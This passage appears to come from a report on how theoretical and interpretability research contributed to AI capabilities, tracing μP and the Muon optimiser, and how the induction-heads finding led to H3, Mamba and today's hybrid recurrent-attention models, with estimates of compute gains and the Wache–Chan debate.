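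Transformers have the same problem. *Tensor Programs V* reports that under the standard rules, after one training step, the outputs and attention scores grow without limit as the model gets wider, while the embeddings change by the same amount at every width. A shared learning rate low enough to control a wide model's outputs therefore barely trains its embeddings.

*An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer* (Lingle, 2024) measured how far the best learning rate moves in practice. The table shows the validation loss of standard transformers at three widths, with the best result for each width in bold.

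| Width | Learning rate 0.001 | Learning rate 0.004 | Learning rate 0.016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 3.841 | 3.757 | **3.706** |
| 512 | 3.013 | **2.967** | 2.987 |
| 2,048 | **2.738** | 2.902 | 7.247 |

Each time the width quadruples, the best learning rate falls to about a quarter of its previous value. It may be even lower for the widest model, since 0.001 was the lowest value Lingle tried. A developer who tuned the smallest model and copied its learning rate to the largest would have got a loss of 7.247, meaning the run had failed.

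### The rules and the procedure

Most language models train with Adam or its variant AdamW. These optimisers rescale each parameter's step so that all parameters move by roughly the same amount, which the learning rate sets. μP then has these rules for a model of width n:

| Part of the model | Variance of initial weights | Learning rate under Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | constant | constant |
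| Hidden layers | 1/n | 1/n |
| Output layer | 1/n² | 1/n |

μP sets each layer's learning rate according to how many inputs its units add up. A hidden unit sums n inputs. If all n of its weights shift in a direction that matches the input, the effects add up too, so each shift has to be n times smaller. The embedding layer looks up one vector for each token instead of summing inputs, so its learning rate can stay the same as the model gets wider. A developer going from a width of 256 to 4,096 would divide the learning rate of the hidden and output layers by 16 and leave the embedding layer's unchanged. μP also changes attention, dividing the dot product of two tokens' vectors by d, the number of entries in each vector, instead of by √d.

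The transfer procedure, which the authors call μTransfer, has three steps:

1. Set up the large model according to μP.
2. Tune a much smaller version of it.
3. Copy the settings to the large model and train it once.

The theory covers transfer across width. In experiments, settings also transferred across depth, batch size and length of training, with some exceptions. Settings that prevent a model from memorising its data, such as dropout and weight decay, do not transfer, because their best values depend on the size of both the model and the dataset.

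### What the first tests showed

To tune BERT-large, a language model with 350 million parameters, the researchers tried 256 combinations of settings on a version with 13 million. The search used about as much compute as training BERT-large once. With the settings they found, BERT-large had a test loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 for the published settings, and did slightly better on two language-understanding tests. When they copied settings from the small model without μP, training diverged.

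The largest experiment used the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. The authors tuned a model with 40 million parameters, using 7% of the compute needed to train the large one. The large model beat the published results for GPT-3 of the same size on most tests and was about as good as the 13-billion-parameter version. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 72.0% without examples in the prompt, against 67.4% for the original. It did worse on one test, LAMBADA with several examples, scoring 74.7% against 79.1%.

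If a 6.7-billion-parameter model matches a 13-billion-parameter model after training on the same amount of text, the compute-equivalent gain is about 1.9×, or 1.8× after counting the compute used for tuning. A gain of 1.8× equals about 7 months of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023. But the new model used a different form of attention from the original, and the researchers' rerun of the baseline used the old form by mistake. They also trained the new model with 32-bit numbers, after frequent failures with the 16-bit numbers used for the baseline. Some of the improvement may come from these changes, so 1.8× is best treated as an upper limit.

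Lingle's independent tests support the basic claim. The best learning rate transferred in most settings, and it also transferred in a larger experiment with models of up to 10 billion parameters. It did not transfer reliably when the normalisation layers had trainable scale factors, or with the usual form of weight decay. Many real models have both, so developers can't assume the rules will work.

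### Who uses it

There is good evidence that some developers who publish their training recipes have adopted μP. *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) cites Cerebras-GPT, MiniCPM, Falcon-H1 and Cohere's Command A as models that used some version of it. These models are capable, but none was the strongest of its time.

The evidence that the leading closed models used μP is indirect. Blake, Eichenberg and colleagues (2025) noted in *u-μP* that OpenAI's GPT-4 report lists *Tensor Programs V* among its references but never cites it in the text. This proves little by itself, but OpenAI staff had helped write *Tensor Programs V* and had an obvious use for it. *u-μP* also reports that the published code of xAI's Grok contains multipliers resembling those in μP. The inference that Grok used μP is fairly strong, since Yang had moved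 to xAI by 2023.

Meta's April 2025 announcement of Llama 4 described MetaP, a technique for setting each layer's learning rate and initial scale. Meta said the settings carried over across batch size, width, depth and number of training tokens. μP has much the same purpose, so a connection is likely, but Meta has not confirmed one and gave no formulas for MetaP. The only evidence that Claude or Gemini used μP is rumour.

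### Deeper models and mixtures of experts

μP was a theory of width, and large models also have more layers. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total that passes through the whole network, so a deeper network makes more additions. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, introduced CompleteP, which shrinks each layer's contribution in proportion to the number of layers. Several of them work at Cerebras, a company that makes AI chips. One, Joel Hestness, had led Baidu's early research on scaling laws.

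In their tests, the best learning rate stayed the same across depths only under CompleteP. For models with about 1.5 billion parameters outside the embeddings, CompleteP needed 11.8% less compute than μP (a 1.13× gain) when the model had the best shape, and 34.4% less (a 1.52× gain) when it had 179 layers. The smaller gain is more relevant to most developers, who rarely build such deep, narrow models. At a sixfold yearly rate, it equals about 0.8 months of progress.

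Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which contain a large number of small feed-forward networks, the experts, and send each token through only a few of them. In August 2026, Kim, Lee and colleagues at the Korean company Kakao extended μP to these models in *Let's Scale Step by Step*. They scaled a model from 0.6 billion to 30.7 billion parameters by increasing its width and adding experts. The best learning rate stayed the same with μP but changed without it.

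μP doesn't cover the length of training, so the Kakao team combined it with a fitted law. They trained a model with 10.8 billion parameters on about 500 billion tokens at five learning rates, and measured how the best rate fell as training went on. They then extended this trend as a straight line on a logarithmic scale to predict the best rate for 10 trillion tokens, twenty times further than the data. They used the predicted rate to train a model with 155 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active for each token.

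The search took 6.5 × 10²² FLOP. Searching over model widths as well would have added 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Kim and colleagues estimate that the search used about a hundredth as much compute as the full run, although the 6ND approximation gives about a sixteenth. The loss had no sudden jumps during training, which shows that the learning rate was usable. But the team did not have the resources to try other learning rates at full scale, so nobody knows how close it was to the best one.

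### What critics have found

Three recent studies question how much of the benefit comes from μP.

A change to a layer's weights has the most effect when it points in the same direction as the layer's input. At the start of training, the updates line up with the input but the random weights don't, and this difference grows with width. μP compensates by making updates smaller in wider models, which assumes that the difference lasts. Kosson and colleagues tested this assumption by training models similar to Meta's Llama. The difference quickly shrank until updates and weights lined up with the input about equally well at every width, so μP made the updates of wide models too small for the rest of training.

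They trace the failure to batch size. Infinite-width theory assumes the network's width is much larger than the number of examples in a batch. Their batches held about a million tokens, while no layer had more than 6,144 inputs. In such a batch, the other tokens affect each token far more than its own contribution does.

According to Kosson and colleagues, transfer still works because of weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. Over time, this makes the size of an update relative to the weights depend only on the product of the learning rate and the decay coefficient. Earlier researchers had found that μP works best if the developer keeps this product fixed, raising the decay as μP lowers the learning rate. Kosson and colleagues showed that this gradually cancels μP's scaling. A model 16 times as wide starts with updates a sixteenth of the usual relative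 size, which then grow back to normal.

On this account, μP works mainly as a longer warmup. Kosson and colleagues got most of the same benefit without μP by adding a warmup that rose exponentially, but this needed some tuning and was less stable at high learning rates. Lengthening the usual linear warmup did not work. They still consider μP with this type of weight decay a "perfectly valid and practical" method, so their result challenges the explanation of why μP works more than its use in practice.

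Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, challenge the recipe itself. They trained mixture-of-experts models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters at different learning rates and fitted a law for the best one:

learning rate ∝ N^−0.22 × D^−0.35.

Doubling the number of parameters lowers the best learning rate by about 14%, and doubling the number of training tokens lowers it by about 22%. The fitted learning rate gave better results than μTransfer for models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens. After a final stage of training on higher-quality data, the 4-billion model scored 43.5% on MMLU with the fitted rate and 42.2% with μTransfer. On a similar Chinese test, it scored 42.8% with the fitted rate and 40.6% with μTransfer.

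They also looked for the blow-up that motivated μP and did not find it. Their models used QK-Norm, a now common addition that normalises the vectors attention compares. When they calculated the attention scores without QK-Norm, the scores grew with width as Yang and Hu had predicted. QK-Norm had therefore removed part of the problem that μP was meant to solve.

This is the most direct evidence against μP at a realistic scale, but it doesn't isolate μP very well. To reach 500 billion tokens, the μTransfer side of the comparison needed extra rules from other papers for weight decay and training length, and a fault in any of these rules would make μP look worse. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting the effect of training length directly, but they did not compare their method with a law fitted to both quantities. For now, a developer with enough compute to fit a law has no clear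 reason to prefer μP. μP may still be the cheaper option for a developer who can't train models of several sizes.

Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, investigated which part of μP produces its benefit. They counted four differences between μP and the standard rules under AdamW: the learning rate of the embeddings, the learning rate of the normalisation layers, the initial size of the output weights and the scaling of attention. They tested all 16 combinations and found that the embeddings' learning rate accounted for almost all of the benefit. Raising it under the standard rules was enough to match μP on all their measures of transfer, while lowering it under μP made training as unstable as under the standard rules.

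Kalra and Barkeshli's version of the standard rules already divides every learning rate by the width. To match μP, a developer therefore needs to know two things: that the learning rate should fall as the model gets wider, and that the embeddings are an exception. Their models had at most about a billion parameters, and they ran each setting only once.

The critics also disagree with one another. Kalra and Barkeshli got reliable transfer without weight decay, and found that weight decay did not fix the least stable versions. Zhou and colleagues found no benefit from tuning the embeddings' learning rate separately, perhaps because QK-Norm had already made their models stable. Blake and colleagues found that the best learning rate for the embeddings should fall as 1/√n, which lies between the standard rule and μP, but said they had no theoretical justification for it. These results suggest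 that much of μP is unnecessary in modern models, but they don't show which part a given model still needs.

### Whether trial and error would have been enough

Engineers knew before μP that larger models need lower learning rates. OpenAI increased the width 16-fold and lowered the learning rate tenfold from the smallest GPT-3 model to the largest. Kaplan's group had also published a formula relating the learning rate to model size. Anyone who plotted a few sweeps like Lingle's could have found that the best rate falls roughly as 1/n.

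The rule for embeddings is harder to find this way because the symptoms are misleading. Kalra and Barkeshli found that training the embeddings too slowly makes the whole model unstable near its best learning rate. An engineer who sees instability will usually lower the learning rate for every layer, which stabilizes training but produces a worse model, and the engineer doesn't find the cause. Yang and Hu's theory directly identifies the embeddings, because they are the part of the model that does not sum across its width.

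Even so, engineers had found part of the answer by 2019. *Tensor Programs V* notes that fairseq, a widely used library from Facebook, already gave the embeddings small initial values and multiplied them by √n. Under Adam, this makes the embeddings learn √n times faster relative to their size. If the overall learning rate falls as 1/n, the embeddings' effective rate falls as 1/√n, the rule Blake and colleagues later found by experiment.

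The Chinese company DeepSeek also published a purely empirical substitute, fitted laws for learning rate and batch size, in January 2024, 22 months after *Tensor Programs V*. Theory probably gave developers a reliable method one or two years early, and gave those without much compute a method that needed less of it. The speedup for the leading developers depends on how badly they would have tuned their models without the theory. They already had the staff and compute for large sweeps, so their gain was likely well below the 1.8× of the GPT-3 test.

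### From μP to the Muon optimiser

The same line of theory may have had a larger effect through Muon, an optimiser that appeared in 2024 and has begun to replace AdamW in some large training runs.

The connection runs through Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023), in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, who derived μP again using only basic linear algebra. A layer's weights form a matrix, and the spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. They showed that μP amounts to a single condition: the weights and each update to them should both have a spectral norm proportional to

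√(n_out / n_in),

where n_in and n_out are the lengths of the layer's input and output vectors. The spectral norm is a sensible measure because the update from a training example lines up with that example's input and so stretches it as much as it can stretch anything. Adam controls the size of each entry in the matrix instead, which says much less about the effect of the whole update.

This suggests a different way to train. An optimiser tries to reduce the loss as much as possible with a step of limited size. As Nagwekar (2025), in *Towards Guided Descent*, explains, the best direction depends on how one measures size. With ordinary distance, it is directly against the gradient. To find it for the spectral norm, one writes the gradient as

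G = P S Qᵀ,

where P and Q contain a set of directions and S contains the strength of the gradient along each of them. The best step is then −PQᵀ, which keeps the directions and makes all the strengths equal. Mathematicians call this orthogonalising the matrix.

Computing P and Q exactly at every step would be slow. Muon takes a running average of recent gradients, scales it down to a matrix X, and replaces X five times with

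3.4445 X − 4.7750 (XXᵀ)X + 2.0315 (XXᵀ)²X.

The directions stay the same, and each strength s becomes 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵. After five rounds, strengths of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 are all about 0.7. Directions that differed in strength by a factor of a hundred now have about the same influence on the update, so the model also learns from patterns that would otherwise have little effect on it. The method needs only matrix multiplication, which AI chips do very quickly. Muon applies only to the hidden layers, and AdamW still trains the embeddings and the output layer.

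Muon's designers developed it in a public contest to train a small GPT-2 model as fast as possible. *Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reports that the optimizer improved the speed record by a factor of 1.35. In February 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published *Muon Is Scalable for LLM Training*, which reported that Muon reached the same loss as AdamW with about 52% of the compute. That is a gain of roughly 2×, equal to 4.6 months of progress at a rate of sixfold per year.

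Controlled comparisons have found much smaller speedups. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), Kaiyue Wen and colleagues at Stanford tuned AdamW and ten rival optimisers with equal care. Muon and similar methods were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Wen and colleagues attribute the larger claims partly to poorly tuned baselines. A 1.1× speedup equals little more than half a month of progress. If the speedup keeps shrinking with scale, Muon makes little difference to training the largest models.

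Developers seem to expect more than that. Moonshot used a version of Muon to train Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, and Kakao used Muon for its 155-billion-parameter model. PyTorch, the standard library for training neural networks, now includes it. Companies would be unlikely to change optimiser on such expensive runs for no benefit, though they may value stability as well as speed. A gain between 1.1× and 2× is plausible, and the evidence is better for the lower half of that range.

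Muon also retains some of μP's ability to transfer learning rates across model sizes. Jordan and colleagues tell users they should not need to retune the learning rate as a model grows. This depends on how one scales the updates. PyTorch offers three options, including one that Jeremy Bernstein derived from the spectral norm. Kim and colleagues found that Muon's best learning rate still changed with model width unless they applied μP's scaling.

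It is hard to tell whether the theory came before the method. The spectral condition appeared a year before Muon, and Bernstein co-wrote both. In September 2024, Bernstein and Laker Newhouse showed that a simplified form of an older optimiser called Shampoo takes the steepest step under the spectral norm, and they suggested the kind of repeated multiplication that Muon uses. Both then worked on Muon. But results in the contest determined which version survived, and the designers chose the numbers in the formula partly because they worked well, according to a comment in the copy of the code used by NequIP, a chemistry package. Bernstein did not publish a full derivation of Muon until 2025.

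The best evidence of what would have happened without the theory is Shampoo, an optimiser that researchers at Google introduced in 2018 using different mathematics and no reference to infinite width. Nagwekar notes that it later beat other methods in AlgoPerf, a public benchmark for training speed. Engineers were already working to reduce the computation such optimisers needed, and would probably have reached something close to Muon. The theory showed which part of Shampoo to keep, which may have saved a year or more of searching. Infinite-width theory was only partly responsible for that, since Bernstein had studied how to measure distances between networks before taking up μP.

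## Induction heads and the design of new architectures

The Anthropic researchers who discovered induction heads were trying to make AI safer, unlike the researchers behind μP. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) argue that people who can reverse-engineer a language model may be able to deal with its safety problems more systematically. Their co-authors include Kaplan, McCandlish, Brown and Amodei, who had worked on scaling laws at OpenAI. Less than ten months later, a group at Stanford University drew on the finding to design a new type of language model. Safety researchers cite this case more than any other when they discuss capability externalities.

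### How an induction head works

An induction head continues a pattern that has already appeared in the text. If B came after A earlier, and A appears again, the head raises the probability of B. For example, if a story introduces a character called Ada Quill, an induction head makes "Quill" more likely the next time "Ada" appears, even if the name was nowhere in the training data.

This takes two attention heads in different layers:

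1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of "Quill" now also carries the information that the previous token was "Ada".
2. When "Ada" appears again, the induction head looks for a position whose previous token was "Ada". It finds "Quill" and raises the probability of that token.

An ordinary transformer with only one layer can't do this, because the second step needs the output of the first.

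Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads produce most in-context learning, a model's ability to predict better as it reads more of a text, without any change to its parameters. They measured in-context learning by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th. Their proposal includes looser versions of the mechanism that match similar tokens as well as identical ones.

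"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" studied 34 transformers during training. In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning improved suddenly early on, just as induction heads formed. To check that this was not a coincidence, the researchers changed the architecture so that a head could see each token's predecessor directly, without needing a head in an earlier layer to supply it. Even one-layer models then formed induction heads, and their in-context learning improved at the same time. Switching off induction heads in small models also greatly reduced in-context learning.

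Olsson and colleagues propose that induction heads account for most of a model's ability to learn from its prompt. They call their evidence strong and causal for small models that contain only attention layers, but correlational for large models. Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt cast some doubt on the claim for large models in 2025, when they found that a different type of head matters more for learning a task from a few examples. But the Stanford group needed only the weaker claim that models bad at the kind of recall induction heads perform will also be bad at language.

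### State space models

An attention head uses a query, a key and a value vector for each token. It matches the current token's query against the keys of earlier tokens and copies the values of the best matches. The head compares each token with every earlier one, so a text twice as long needs four times as many comparisons. The model must also store the keys and values of all earlier tokens while it generates text. This store, the KV cache, grows with the text and can fill a chip's memory.

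A state space model instead carries a state of fixed size, which it updates at each token:

x_i = A x_(i−1) + B u_i and y_i = C x_i + D u_i.

Here u_i is the input at position i, x_i is the state and y_i is the output. A determines how much of the old state remains, B what the new token adds to it, and C what the layer reads out from it. Training sets all four matrices. Generating the next token takes the same time and memory whether the text so far has a hundred tokens or a million.

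Processing a training text one token at a time would be slow, but the model can compute the outputs for all tokens together because the matrices are the same at every step. An input from k tokens ago always has the weight CAᵏB, so the output is a convolution, a weighted sum in which the weights depend only on distance. The fast Fourier transform can compute it in about N log N operations for N tokens. Going from 1,000 tokens to 100,000 multiplies the work of attention by 10,000, but the work of the convolution by only about 170.

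The fixed weights are also a weakness, because the layer treats an earlier token according to how long ago it appeared, while attention can pick out a token because of what it is. By 2022, state space models did very well on audio and other continuous signals, but were clearly worse than transformers at language.

### Two recall tests and the H3 layer

*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) investigated this gap with two small tests. In the induction-head test, a special marker appears in a sequence of random tokens and again at the end, and the model must give the token that followed the marker the first time. In the associative-recall test, the model reads pairs of keys and values, such as *a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1*, followed by one of the keys, and must give the matching value. If the key is *a*, the answer is 2. The paper justified the tests by citing Olsson and colleagues' argument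 that this ability accounts for most in-context learning.

Two earlier state space models, S4D and Gated State Spaces (GSS), did badly. Fu and colleagues concluded that these models lacked two abilities, remembering what came after a particular token and comparing tokens with each other. They designed a layer called H3 to provide both:

output = Q ⊙ diagonal(shift(K) ⊙ V).

Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry. "Shift" and "diagonal" are two state space models with different forms of the matrix A. In the example above, the layer can find the answer as follows:

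1. The shift layer's matrix moves every entry of the state down by one place, so the state is a list of recent inputs. When the model reads 2, this layer supplies the key of the previous token, *a*.
2. The first multiplication combines that key with the value of the current token. It works as a gate that lets 2 through only because *a* came before it.
3. The diagonal layer's matrix scales each entry of the state separately and can preserve it over a long text. It stores the 2.
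4. When *a* appears again, multiplying by its query releases the stored 2.

The shift layer does the job of the first head in Anthropic's circuit, and the other steps do the job of the induction head. Olsson and colleagues had made much the same change to attention by giving heads direct access to the previous token.

The table shows the two-layer models' scores on the tests. It also shows the perplexity (lower is better) of 12-layer models with about 125 million parameters on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. Random guessing would score 5% on the first test and 25% on the second.

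| Layer type | Induction-head test | Associative recall | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | not reported |
| GSS | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Attention (transformer) | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | n/a |

H3 came within 0.4 points of the transformer. A hybrid model that kept attention in two of its 12 layers and used H3 in the rest beat the transformer by 1.0 point. Under Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, in which ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, that improvement is equivalent to using roughly 1.4 times the compute, or about four months of progress at the 2012–2023 rate. This conversion is very rough, since the law describes larger models trained in a different way.

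The GSS hybrid's result is the most useful figure for judging what interpretability contributed. GSS barely beat random guessing on the induction-head test, but with two attention layers it also beat the transformer, by 0.8 points. Replacing GSS with the layer designed around recall added only another 0.2 points, a gain of about 1.07× by the same conversion. Once a model has some attention, whether its other layers can do recall seems to matter much less. The tests were also an imperfect guide to language ability, since GSS did worse than S4D on both but had better perplexity.

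Fu and colleagues then trained hybrids with up to 2.7 billion parameters. The largest had a perplexity of 5.4 on the Pile, a large public text collection, compared with 5.7 for GPT-Neo, a public transformer of the same size. A hybrid with 1.3 billion parameters generated text 2.4 times as fast as a transformer after a 1,536-token prompt and 1.5 times as fast after a 512-token prompt. Models of this size also depended on the paper's other contribution, a faster way to compute long convolutions on graphics chips, which was unrelated to interpretability.

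### Hyena, Zoology and Mamba

In February 2023, Michael Poli and colleagues, some of them from the same Stanford group, published Hyena, an architecture that replaced H3's state space layers with long convolutions whose weights come from a small neural network. They reported that Hyena needed 20% less training compute to match a transformer on texts of about 2,000 tokens, a gain of 1.25×. They wrote in their acknowledgements that the work would not have been possible without several things, including research on the mechanistic understanding of transformers, and named the paper by Olsson and colleagues. Capability researchers rarely credit interpretability so directly, although people tend to be generous in acknowledgements.

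Ten months later, the Stanford group's paper *Zoology* showed that the original test had been too easy. Models like H3 and Hyena passed it but still did worse than transformers on real text. Simran Arora, Sabri Eyuboglu and colleagues traced 82% of the difference to tokens that a model could predict by recalling something from earlier in the same text. On those tokens, an attention model with 70 million parameters beat a Hyena-style model with 1.4 billion.

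In the old test, a model had to recall one value at the end of a short sequence, but real text requires many recalls at unpredictable points. *Zoology* therefore introduced multi-query associative recall, in which the model reads many key-value pairs and then has to recall the values for several keys. This became a standard test for new architectures. The improvement to the test came from counting errors on ordinary text, which did not require looking inside a model.

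Mamba, designed by Albert Gu and Tri Dao, appeared in the same month. Gu had developed much of the earlier work on state space models, and Dao had co-led the work on H3. In a Mamba layer, B, C and the rate at which the state fades all change with the current token, so the layer can store an important token and ignore a trivial one. Gu and Dao built Mamba's basic block by merging H3's block with a feed-forward network. They also used an induction-head test, crediting Olsson and colleagues, and reported that a model trained on sequences of 256 tokens still passed at a million. However, Batista, Vatai and Wahib (2026) note in *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* that Mamba's and Hyena's language models were trained on ordinary text with contexts of at most about 2,000 tokens.

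### The hybrids now in use

Developers began to combine Mamba with attention, which it had not replaced. In March 2024 the Israeli company AI21 released Jamba, which has one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers. AI21 had found that a pure Mamba model often failed to follow the format of the examples in its prompt. The hybrid did not have this problem. AI21 found what looked like induction heads in its attention layers, so the concept helped to explain a design that already worked.

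Later developers recognise H3 as an early example of this approach. *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026), from the company behind the video app Kuaishou, credits the H3 hybrid with showing that a little full attention can make up for what state space models lack. The follow-up report, *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026), lists H3 alongside Jamba and the more recent Kimi Linear.

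The strongest hybrids with published designs do not use H3 or Mamba layers. They use linear attention, which stores keys and values in a matrix of fixed size. In the notation of Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, the basic version updates its memory S by

S_t = S_(t−1) + k_t v_tᵀ,

where k_t and v_t are the key and value of the current token. Multiplying the memory by a query then returns the values whose keys resemble it. The memory never discards anything, so stored items increasingly interfere with one another. There are two common remedies. A forget gate multiplies the old memory by a number below one, so that old items fade. The delta rule first removes what the memory holds under the current key:

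S_t = (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) S_(t−1) + β_t k_t v_tᵀ.

If β_t is 1 and the key has length 1, looking up that key afterwards returns exactly the new value. Gated DeltaNet, published in December 2024, combines the two remedies.

Alibaba's Qwen team adopted Gated DeltaNet in 2025. The announcement, *Qwen3-Next*, says that linear attention is "fast but weak at recall" and that standard attention takes a lot of computation. In the team's experiments, Gated DeltaNet was better at in-context learning than Mamba-2 (Mamba's successor) or sliding-window attention, which limits each token to looking back a fixed distance. Models with three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer beat models with only one kind of layer. Recall clearly influenced the choice, but the announcement does not name a recall test, and its ten references include neither H3 nor the paper on induction heads.

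Moonshot AI described its tests in much more detail. In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) introduced Kimi Delta Attention, which extends Gated DeltaNet by giving each entry of the key its own rate of forgetting. They compared it with Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 on three artificial tasks: repeating a sequence backwards, multi-query associative recall, and keeping track of 64 separate stacks of items. Kimi Delta Attention did best on all three, and Mamba-2 failed all three in this set-up. They justified the recall test by its known correlation with language performance, which the Stanford group had found earlier.

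Moonshot also chose to use three recurrent layers for each attention layer. With equal training compute, this ratio gave a perplexity of 5.65 on validation text, compared with 5.77 for attention alone and 5.82 for 15 recurrent layers per attention layer. In larger experiments, the hybrid trained about 1.16 times as efficiently as full attention, which equals one month of progress if training efficiency improves sixfold a year.

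The savings when a finished model runs are much larger:

| Model | Recurrent layers | Attention layers | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next (2025) | 36 Gated DeltaNet | 12 | Over 10 times the throughput of a dense 32-billion-parameter model beyond 32,000 tokens |
| Kimi Linear (2025) | 3 Kimi Delta Attention for each attention layer | 1 in 4 | Up to 75% less KV cache, and up to 6 times the writing speed at a million tokens |
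| Qwen3.5 (2026) | 3 Gated DeltaNet for each attention layer | 1 in 4 | 3.4 times the throughput of Qwen3-235B at 32,000 tokens, and 7.3 times at 256,000 |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 69 Kimi Delta Attention | 24 | KV cache of 27 KB per token, compared with 105 KB if every layer used attention |

The Qwen figures overstate the benefit of the hybrid design. Qwen3-Next is also a mixture of experts that uses only 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters for each token, which would make it much faster than a dense model even without the hybrid design. The Qwen3.5 figures come from a chart by the Qwen team that The Decoder published. Other changes also affect these figures, but the advantage doubles as the text gets longer, as one would expect if most layers no longer keep a growing cache.

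The figures for Kimi K3 isolate the effect better. SGLang, a project that makes software for running language models, calculated the cache for the real model and for a hypothetical version with attention in all 93 layers. At a million tokens, a single user's cache takes up about 27 GB in the real model and about 105 GB in the hypothetical one. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from a similar project called vLLM, says the remaining attention layers are there to preserve exact recall over the whole text.

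Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so hybrids evidently work at very large scale. Kimi (2026), Moonshot's model team, reports that K3 trails only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol among the models compared, and that its training was about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2's. New connections between layers, sparser experts and better data also contributed to this gain, so only part of it can come from the hybrid design. Alibaba has also kept its hybrid design. LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) reports that the Qwen team combined Gated DeltaNet with attention from Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.8, and that an early preview of Qwen4 retains Gated DeltaNet in 36 of 48 layers.

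Some hybrids have a different origin. Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss combine full attention with sliding windows, as Batista and colleagues explain. This idea predates the discovery of induction heads, since GPT-3 alternated full attention with local attention in 2020. Other developers have avoided recurrent layers. DeepSeek-V4.1 uses a compressed form of attention that covers only part of the text, and MiniMax released a large linear-attention hybrid in January 2025 but returned to full attention for its next main model that October.

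### Recent research on recall

The theory of hybrids came after the models were in use. In March 2026, Cooper, Diakonikolas and colleagues proved in *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* that for a family of artificial tasks, a pure transformer or state space model needs either many parameters or a large working memory. For two of these tasks, a version of associative recall and selective copying, they constructed hybrids that need neither. In their experiments, trained hybrids also outperformed pure models with up to six times as many parameters.

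Two papers from November 2026 examine what happens inside trained models. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) studied Qwen3.5 and IBM's Granite 4.0, a hybrid with Mamba-2 layers. They gave each model a list of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key. Removing the first recurrent layer cut accuracy to 5% or less, even with all the attention layers intact. This result conflicts with researchers' usual assumption that the attention layers do the recall while the recurrent layers compress the text.

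They then found a block of recurrent layers that determines what an attention layer looks for. They ran a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on two prompts with the same list but different questions, and copied this block's output at the last position from the first run into the second. In 97% to 99% of cases, the model then answered the first prompt's question. The recurrent layers therefore build the query, and attention looks up the answer. Zeng and colleagues note that this kind of knowledge helps developers determine which layers they can remove or redesign without damaging recall. An explanation of how models work led to the design of H3 in the same way, though it is too early for any released model to have used Zeng and colleagues' result.

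Lindqvist and Orvieto's results raise a problem for the tests. They trained models of about 340 million parameters with several kinds of linear attention, and looked at rare pairs of tokens that had already appeared in the same text. When the earlier appearance was at least 512 tokens back, the loss on the second token of the pair was 0.33 higher with Kimi Delta Attention than with full attention. On most other tokens, the loss was almost the same.

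The fixed-size memory was large enough for the task. When Lindqvist and Orvieto trained a single layer directly on recall, with a memory the same size as in one layer of their language models, it retrieved 3,442 of 4,096 pairs. Ordinary text gives a model little practice, because only about 1.7% of tokens require this kind of recall. Repeating sentences within the training text, and giving more weight to tokens that benefit from a long context, closed the long-distance gap without any change to the architecture, though the model got slightly worse at predicting text in general. The tests used for H3 and Kimi Linear train a model on the recall task itself, so they show what an architecture can learn to do, but Lindqvist and Orvieto found that ordinary training may not teach it.

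### Wache and Chan on H3

In 2023, the safety researcher Magdalena Wache presented H3 as a real example of a risk that had until then been mostly theoretical. Wache noted that H3 could handle longer texts than a transformer with the same amount of computation, and that its designers had drawn on interpretability. Wache did not think that H3 or Hyena would bring advanced AI much closer, and thought this type of architecture was unlikely to become the state of the art. But the example made Wache take the downsides of publishing interpretability research more seriously.

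Lawrence Chan, another safety researcher, replied that H3 should not change anyone's mind very much. Chan wrote that authors had credited interpretability for capability advances before, but as far as Chan knew, none of those advances had contributed to state-of-the-art models or lasted as models grew. Chan cited the "bitter lesson", Rich Sutton's argument that general methods with more compute usually beat structure that people design by hand. Chan also accepted that a single exception could have a very large effect.

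Chan's description was accurate in 2023, but later hybrids have weakened the argument from scale. Models with 125 million to 2.8 trillion parameters have combined recurrent layers with a little attention, and some of the best models with public weights now use this design. Wache's forecast about this type of architecture was also too pessimistic if it covers hybrids, although H3 itself is obsolete. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the architectures of their leading models, so it is unknown whether any of the very strongest models use such a design.

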